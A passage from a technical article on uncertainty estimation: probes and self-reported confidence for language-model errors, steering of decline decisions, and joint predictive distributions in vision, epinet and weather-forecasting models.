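The U-Lens did best on benchmarks the probes had not been trained on, but for all three models a linear probe did better on the benchmark it was trained on. Each probe used 512 labelled answers, half for fitting and half for choosing settings. A developer who can collect that many for each task should probably train probes, and use something like the U-Lens where labels are missing. The simpler mass-mean probe was worse than the linear probe on its training benchmark and usually better on others, which fits the finding that the best features on one task may not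 transfer to another.

The individual results behind the averages differ widely. On Gemma 4, a linear probe trained on graduate-level questions had an AUROC of 75.0% on olympiad mathematics, nearly as high as the 78.5% of a probe trained on olympiad mathematics itself. A probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of only 38.2% on the graduate-level questions.

### Asking the model for its confidence

A user can also ask the model how sure it is. This needs no access to activations and can be used for any task that the user can describe. It did badly in both comparisons above, which asked the model whether the proposed answer was true. On Mistral-7B's Winobias answers, its AUROC was 0.40, which is below chance. Even when Braun and colleagues applied linear probes to benchmarks they weren't trained on, the probes did slightly better on average than asking, although asking was nearly as good for Qwen3.5.

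In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer a multiple-choice question and then choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than the probabilities the models gave to their chosen options. But adding the ratings to the probabilities improved predictions of when a model would decline to answer, so the two contain partly different information.

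Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately. Ahdritz and colleagues describe an early example, in which Lin and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models to write down their confidence on arithmetic problems. A reward for right answers alone gives a model no reason to admit doubt. One solution is to subtract a penalty of $(q-z)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

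$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by stating $q=p$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

This reward favours honest statements of confidence only on the questions used in training. A model that gets 70% of geography questions right could reduce the penalty by stating 70% confidence for all of them, which would be calibrated but wouldn't help identify the wrong answers. Distinguishing easy questions from hard ones would reduce the penalty further, but the model may not learn to do so. We should therefore test whether a trained model tends to state higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, and whether its statements remain reliable on new tasks, as we would for a probe.

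### What the spread of several probes measures

A developer might train ten probes on the same activations and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, as with an ensemble. The objection is that this measures uncertainty about the probe rather than the language model's uncertainty about the world.

Suppose a model's activations for a certain kind of question show that it will be right half the time. If all ten probes are trained on enough labelled answers, they will each output about 0.5, so their spread will be close to zero even though the answer is as uncertain as it can be. With only thirty labelled answers, the outputs might range from 0.2 to 0.8. Collecting more labels would shrink this range without changing the language model.

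The ten probes also differ less than ten randomly initialized heads would. The training loss given earlier has a single minimum, so probes trained to that minimum on the same answers are identical, whatever their starting weights. The penalty on large weights also sets the weight to zero for any activation that is zero in all the training data. Unlike the heads described earlier, the probes therefore can't disagree about an unfamiliar input through these unused features. They differ only if the developer varies the labelled answers, the layer or the training method.

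The spread still helps show whether a probe has enough training data, but it is less likely to reveal that the probe is being used on a task it doesn't transfer to. Ten probes trained on different samples of TruthfulQA could all learn the same direction and produce the same wrong ranking of HaluEval answers. Comparing separately trained language models can reveal some errors that probes on a single model share, because the models' activations differ too.

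### Whether the model uses the signal

A successful probe shows that activations contain information about errors, but not that the model uses it. For example, activations might record that a question is about an obscure village, and a probe could learn that such questions often get wrong answers, even if this information doesn't affect the model's response. Orgad and colleagues found cases where a probe could pick out the right answer although the model consistently gave a wrong one.

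Researchers test whether a signal affects a model's behaviour by changing the signal and observing what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues first gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an extra option to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time. Its confidence in its first answer predicted whether it declined much better than question difficulty did, with a standardised effect about ten times that of any alternative they tested.

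Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 right answers with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and took the difference as a direction. Adding this direction while the model processed new questions reduced the share it declined to answer to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the share to 66.5%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 53.7% with the direction added and 59.2% with it subtracted. In a statistical analysis, they attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in how the model acts on a given confidence.

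The experiment shows convincingly that this direction affects the decision to decline, but it is less certain that the direction represents confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the option to decline, so the direction could partly represent a preference for declining. The statistical analysis has a similar problem, because its measure of confidence includes the probability of declining, which is nearly the same as the outcome it is meant to explain. A cleaner test would derive the direction from questions without an option to decline and then apply it to questions with one.

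GPT-4o also seems to use its confidence inefficiently when deciding which questions to answer. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90 on the questions used for calibration. Keeping the same number of answers but choosing those with the highest probabilities would give an accuracy of roughly 94%, if right and wrong answers have bell-shaped confidence distributions of equal width. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option when in fact they all had one.

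The behaviour also depends on the model and the wording of the instruction. Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of questions, so Kumaran and colleagues left it out of the analysis. The original instruction to decline below a stated confidence had little effect on Gemma, so they tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

Braun and colleagues also added their four directions to the activations of Qwen3.5. In their examples, the model's answers became hesitant and less confident, even on simple questions. This is weaker evidence that the model uses the signal to judge its answers, because the researchers built the directions to make words of doubt more likely. A model could write "unclear" more often without changing how well it recognises its own errors. A more informative experiment would measure whether changing the signal makes the model check its work, ask for missing information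 or decline to answer, and whether it does so mainly on questions it would have got wrong.

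## Asking one model for a joint distribution over tasks

A probe estimates the chance that one answer is wrong, but as the braking example showed, two such estimates don't determine the chance that both are wrong. The table extends that example, in which 10% of labels and 10% of distances are wrong.

| How the errors fall | Label wrong | Distance wrong | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Distance wrong, if the label is wrong |
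|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 10% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Independently | 10% | 10% | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| Half of them together | 10% | 10% | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |

In general, if the two answers are wrong with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the probability that both are wrong can be anything from $\max(0,a+b-1)$ to $\min(a,b)$. The last column matters when new information arrives. If a radar echo shows that a label is wrong, then in the second row the predicted distance is no more likely to be wrong than before, while in the last row it is certainly wrong.

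A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of answers for a particular input. Suppose a camera shows a small upright figure. A child 1 metre tall at a distance of 8 metres fills the same height in the image as an adult 1.75 metres tall at 14 metres, so a good joint distribution might be:

| | 8 metres | 14 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 0.5 | 0 |
| Adult | 0 | 0.5 |

Two separate heads would give each label and each distance a probability of 0.5. Multiplying these gives 0.25 for every combination, including an adult at 8 metres, who would look much larger. If the program chooses "adult" and "14 metres", the chance that both answers are wrong is 0.5, but multiplying the separate heads' probabilities gives 0.25.

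Listing every combination soon becomes impractical. With 20 labels and 100 distance ranges, one pixel has 2,000 combinations and two pixels have 4 million. The usual solution is to ask one question at a time and use each answer as evidence for the next:

$$p(a,b\mid x)=p(a\mid x)\,p(b\mid a,x).$$

The model would first assign "child" a probability of 0.5 for the figure in the image. After conditioning on "child", it would assign 8 metres a probability of 1.

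### Predicting any part of a scene from any other part

Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, describe a video model that works this way. Their method, PSI, divides each frame into small patches and turns each patch into four tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The first token gives a coarse version of the patch and the others add detail. Additional tokens, called pointers, give the position of the patch and the frame it belongs to. Because the training sequences contain the patches in random order, the model learns to predict any patch from any set of others. If $X$ is the set of known patches and $q$ is an unknown position, the model outputs

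$$\Pr(v \text{ at } q\mid X)\quad\text{for every token } v.$$

The model has 7 billion parameters and no separate heads for depth, motion or object outlines. Users obtain these with queries:

- **Depth:** The user supplies a frame and a sideways camera movement, and the model generates the new view. Nearby points move further across the image, so a point that moves 20 pixels is a quarter as far away as one that moves 5.
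- **Motion:** The user adds a faint dot to one patch of the first frame and finds the patch in the second frame whose predicted probabilities change most.
- **Outlines:** The user copies a patch of an object to a new position in the next frame, and the model completes the frame. Whatever moves along with the patch belongs to the same object.

Kotar and colleagues then converted motion into tokens and continued training, so that the model could predict motion directly or use it as evidence. They have not yet done this for depth or outlines. This limits the joint questions a user can ask, because the depth query and the outline query each generate a different imaginary frame, and nothing pairs the two results. They also leave open how the model would handle categories such as "pedestrian". PSI therefore can't yet give a braking system the probability that an object is both a pedestrian and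 closer than 10 metres.

### The uncertainty of one region

A user can find the uncertainty of a missing patch by calculating the entropy of the model's probabilities for it. The model can produce these probabilities for all missing patches in one pass, which gives a map of uncertainty across the scene.

Suppose a camel's leg will be in either patch A or patch B in the next frame, with equal probability. Each patch has an entropy of 1 bit. If the user reveals that the leg is in A, the entropy of B falls to zero. The entropy of the two patches together is therefore

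$$H(A,B)=H(A)+H(B\mid A)=1+0=1\text{ bit}.$$

Adding the two values on the map would give 2 bits, because the map treats each patch separately. Generating both patches at once also treats them separately, so a quarter of the samples would show two legs and another quarter would show none. Generating them one after the other always gives one leg, but needs a separate step for each patch.

Kotar and colleagues demonstrate the map on a scene with a moving camel. At first, entropy was highest at the camel's limbs and edges. As they repeatedly revealed the patch with the highest entropy and recalculated the map, uncertainty fell across the scene and the predicted frames became nearly identical. They report that revealing fewer than 10% of the next frame's patches is often enough to make the rest almost certain.

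The demonstration shows that the uncertainty responds sensibly to new information, but Kotar and colleagues did not test whether it is calibrated or whether patches with high entropy have larger errors. They measured the accuracy of the answers and the quality of the generated video. For example, 87.3% of the estimated distances on one set of indoor images were accurate, compared with 85.7% for the best of the other methods trained without depth labels.

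The entropy of a patch also isn't specific to a task. For example, the exact appearance of rippling water is hard to predict even if its distance is obvious. A more specific measure is the probability that a patch will move, which the model obtains by adding the probabilities of all movements above a small threshold. If the model gives 0.6 to no movement, 0.3 to movement left and 0.1 to movement right, the probability that the patch will move is 0.4. In the published examples, the model gives cups and toys a higher probability of moving than walls, and a dog's head a higher probability than its body.

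This measure would be easy to test, because the next frame of a video shows what moved. Among patches with a value of 0.4, about 40% should move.

### Several routes to the same quantity

*Unified 3D Scene Understanding Through Physical World Modeling* (Lee, Kotar and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents a related model that handles images, motion and camera position. Its tasks differ only in which quantities the user supplies and which the model predicts. From an image and a camera movement, it predicts how each point will move, which gives the depth. From an image and the motion of every point, it generates the next view.

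Models of this kind can estimate the same quantity in several ways. To estimate depth, a user could move the imaginary camera down or sideways, and have the model either predict the motion directly or generate the new view first and measure the motion from that. If one estimate puts a car in front of a tree and another puts it behind, at least one must be wrong.

Lee and colleagues note that combining depth maps from several random seeds can improve accuracy, and they list reasoning about depth uncertainty among the model's abilities. But their description of the depth method includes no test of whether differences between routes predict errors, which would require comparing those differences with measured depth errors on the same images.

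The order of the questions offers another check. In a true joint distribution,

$$p(a)\,p(b\mid a)=p(b)\,p(a\mid b).$$

Suppose a model assigns "child" a probability of 0.5, and "8 metres" a probability of 0.9 given "child". The joint probability is then 0.45. If the model is asked about distance first and assigns "8 metres" a probability of 0.6, and "child" a probability of 0.6 given "8 metres", the joint probability is 0.36. These four probabilities can't all be right. Like comparing the answers to different tasks, this check misses errors that affect both orders equally.

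Training data can cause errors of that kind. *Perceptual 3D Simulation With Physical World Modeling* (2026) describes a similar model that also has depth tokens, so a user can ask for depth directly or supply motion as extra evidence. According to its supplement, other models produced the depth maps and motion used for training. If those models consistently misjudge glass doors, for example, the new model may learn the mistake and repeat it on every route.

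### Epinets and their random index

The distributions so far describe uncertainty about the scene. Epistemic uncertainty can also link a model's errors. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a drawing that people might call a rabbit or a duck. A network gives each label a probability of 0.5. Either people are divided over the drawing, or they would all choose the same label and the network hasn't learned which one.

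To distinguish these cases, Osband and colleagues give the network a second input, a random index $z$. If the network's predictions change with $z$, more training data might resolve the uncertainty. The table shows an example with two equally likely values of $z$.

| | People are divided | The network lacks data |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "duck" with index 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability of "duck" with index 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
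| One person says "duck" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two people both say "duck" | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The network calculates the last row by multiplying the two probabilities for each index value and then averaging. For inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the formula is

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\int \prod_{t=1}^{n}p(y_t\mid x_t,z)\,dP(z).$$

An ordinary ensemble fits the same scheme. As *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) points out, the index then simply selects a member. An epinet is a cheaper alternative, a small network attached to a large one:

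$$f(x,z)=\mu(x)+\sigma_{\text{learned}}(\phi(x),z)+\sigma_{\text{fixed}}(x,z).$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the output of the large base network and $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation. The fixed part has random weights, so predictions vary with the index even before training. Training adjusts the learned part until the total prediction fits the data for all likely index values. Where there is little relevant data, predictions can still vary with the index. The base network runs only once per input, however many index values the user tries.

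#### The test on ImageNet

Osband and colleagues attached epinets to frozen image classifiers and compared them with ensembles of up to 100 separate networks. They tested predictions for groups of ten images, making each group by drawing repeatedly from the same two photographs. They scored the predictions by joint log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct set of labels.

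Suppose all ten images are copies of one photograph, and the network assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two labels. If it treats the copies as independent, the correct set of ten labels gets a probability of $0.5^{10}$, for a loss of 6.9. If its joint prediction requires all ten labels to be the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.7.

The epinet had a much lower joint loss than the ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. It hardly changed the accuracy of predictions for single images. Repeating exact copies makes the test somewhat artificial, but the results were similar when Osband and colleagues cropped and flipped each copy differently. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) also reports that epinets made much better joint predictions than the base network or an ensemble.

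Joint predictions can matter a great deal for decisions. Suppose two drawings are known to have the same label, which is equally likely to be "rabbit" or "duck", and a player wins by getting exactly one of two guesses right. Guessing "rabbit" for one and "duck" for the other always wins. But multiplying the separate probabilities gives every pair of guesses a 50% chance of winning, so a player who relies on them has no reason to guess different labels. Osband and colleagues prove that decisions based on separate predictions can be no better than random in such cases, while a sufficiently low joint loss guarantees nearly optimal decisions.

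#### From several images to several tasks

These experiments concern several inputs for one task. To cover two tasks on one image, a developer could give both heads an epinet and use the same index for both:

$$p(a,b\mid x)=\int p(a\mid x,z)\,p(b\mid x,z)\,dP(z).$$

Even if the two epinets use the same index, an index value that makes the predicted label wrong need not make the predicted distance wrong when the epinets have unrelated random parts and training scores each task separately.

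A multitask ensemble has an advantage over separate specialists for questions about both tasks at once, because it links the tasks more naturally. In each of the ten complete networks that Landgraf and colleagues trained, both heads use the same encoder, so the network's label and distance form a pair. Ten label specialists and ten distance specialists offer no such pairs, because nothing connects a particular label network to a particular distance network.

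Both designs still miss links between the answers that come from the image. For the child or adult in the earlier example, every network might give each label and each distance a probability of 0.5. The formula multiplies these within each network, so it gives an adult at 8 metres a probability of 0.25. To capture the link, a network would have to predict the distance given the label, or use randomness that affects both answers in the right way.

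The epinet may also offer some protection against feature collapse. Its learned part takes only the base network's representation as input, but in the ImageNet test its fixed part included small random networks that took the image itself as input. Their outputs can differ between two images that the base network maps to the same representation, but the difference may be too small to serve as a warning.

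### Weather forecasts from one noise vector

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) presents FGN, a global weather model that handles both kinds of uncertainty. At each six-hour step, FGN draws 32 random numbers and feeds them into layers throughout the network. A different draw gives a different forecast for the whole world. To cover uncertainty about the network itself, Alet and colleagues trained four separate networks and took 14 forecasts from each.

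Forecasting wind speed requires the joint distribution of the eastward and northward winds, because the same separate forecasts can imply different speeds. Suppose each wind is equally likely to be 0 or 10 metres per second. If the two are always equal, the wind speed is either 0 or 14.1. If one is always 0 when the other is 10, the speed is always 10.

Surprisingly, the training loss compares only one value at one location at a time. For two forecasts $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the true value $y$, it is

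$$\tfrac12\bigl(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|-|x_1-x_2|\bigr).$$

If the true temperature is 15 degrees, forecasts of 17 and 18 have a loss of 2, while forecasts of 14 and 17 have a loss of 0. The last term rewards variation, but nothing in the loss requires forecasts for neighbouring places to fit together. Alet and colleagues think the forecasts do fit together because the same 32 numbers control the variation in all 87 million output values, so the easiest way to get each value right may be to learn how the values vary together. They acknowledge that this explanation is speculative and doesn't guarantee that the forecasts will fit together.

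The table shows how much FGN reduced a common error score for probability forecasts compared with GenCast, an earlier model trained directly on the joint distribution.

| Forecast | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Single values at single locations | 6.5% |
| Averages over regions | 8.7% |
| Maximum values over regions | 7.5% |
| Wind speed, from two wind components | 4.8% |

Some of the improvement in the last three rows must come from better forecasts of the individual values, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the shared noise. But the results show that a model can learn useful joint forecasts without a joint training loss. Even a smaller version with a single network beat GenCast on nearly all measures, so the links between places in the forecasts don't depend on using four networks.

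Alet and colleagues also checked the size of FGN's uncertainty and found that the spread of its forecasts was close to their typical error at all forecast lengths up to 15 days. PSI's uncertainty still needs this kind of test, but the test covers each quantity separately, as per-task calibration does.

A vision model could use the same idea by feeding random numbers into its encoder, so that each draw changes both the predicted label and the predicted distance. An operator could then count how often "pedestrian" and "closer than 10 metres" occur in the same draw. The weather results make this worth trying, but they don't show that it would work for vision.

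### Coherent distributions that are wrong

The probabilities in a joint distribution can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. After feature collapse, for example, a joint distribution computed from the shared representation would be as confidently wrong about the overturned trailer as the separate heads are.

Kotar and colleagues found a similar problem in their own model. Before they added motion tokens, it often predicted a still scene when the image clearly showed movement, such as a person in mid-stride. They say the model gave most of the probability to "no motion" because the range of possible next frames was so large. A distribution concentrated on a still scene has low entropy, so the uncertainty map would show little uncertainty. With motion tokens, the model's video error score on YouTube clips fell from 307 to 173.

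A single learned distribution also leaves out uncertainty about the model's own parameters. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $D$ for the training data, one trained model provides $p(a,b\mid x,\theta)$. The full distribution averages over all the parameters that the data leave plausible:

$$p(a,b\mid x,D)=\int p(a,b\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

Suppose four weather networks estimate the chance that a storm will close both a port and an airport at 2%, 2%, 4% and 40%. Their average is 12%. A thousand forecasts drawn from the first network alone would still give about 2%, because the random numbers used to draw them change the forecast but not what the network has learned.

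One of the networks that Alet and colleagues trained for FGN produced some unstable forecasts. They found the problem by examining its forecasts for a validation year, then trained a replacement from a different random start. If they had missed it, an operator using only that network would have had no other network to compare it with.
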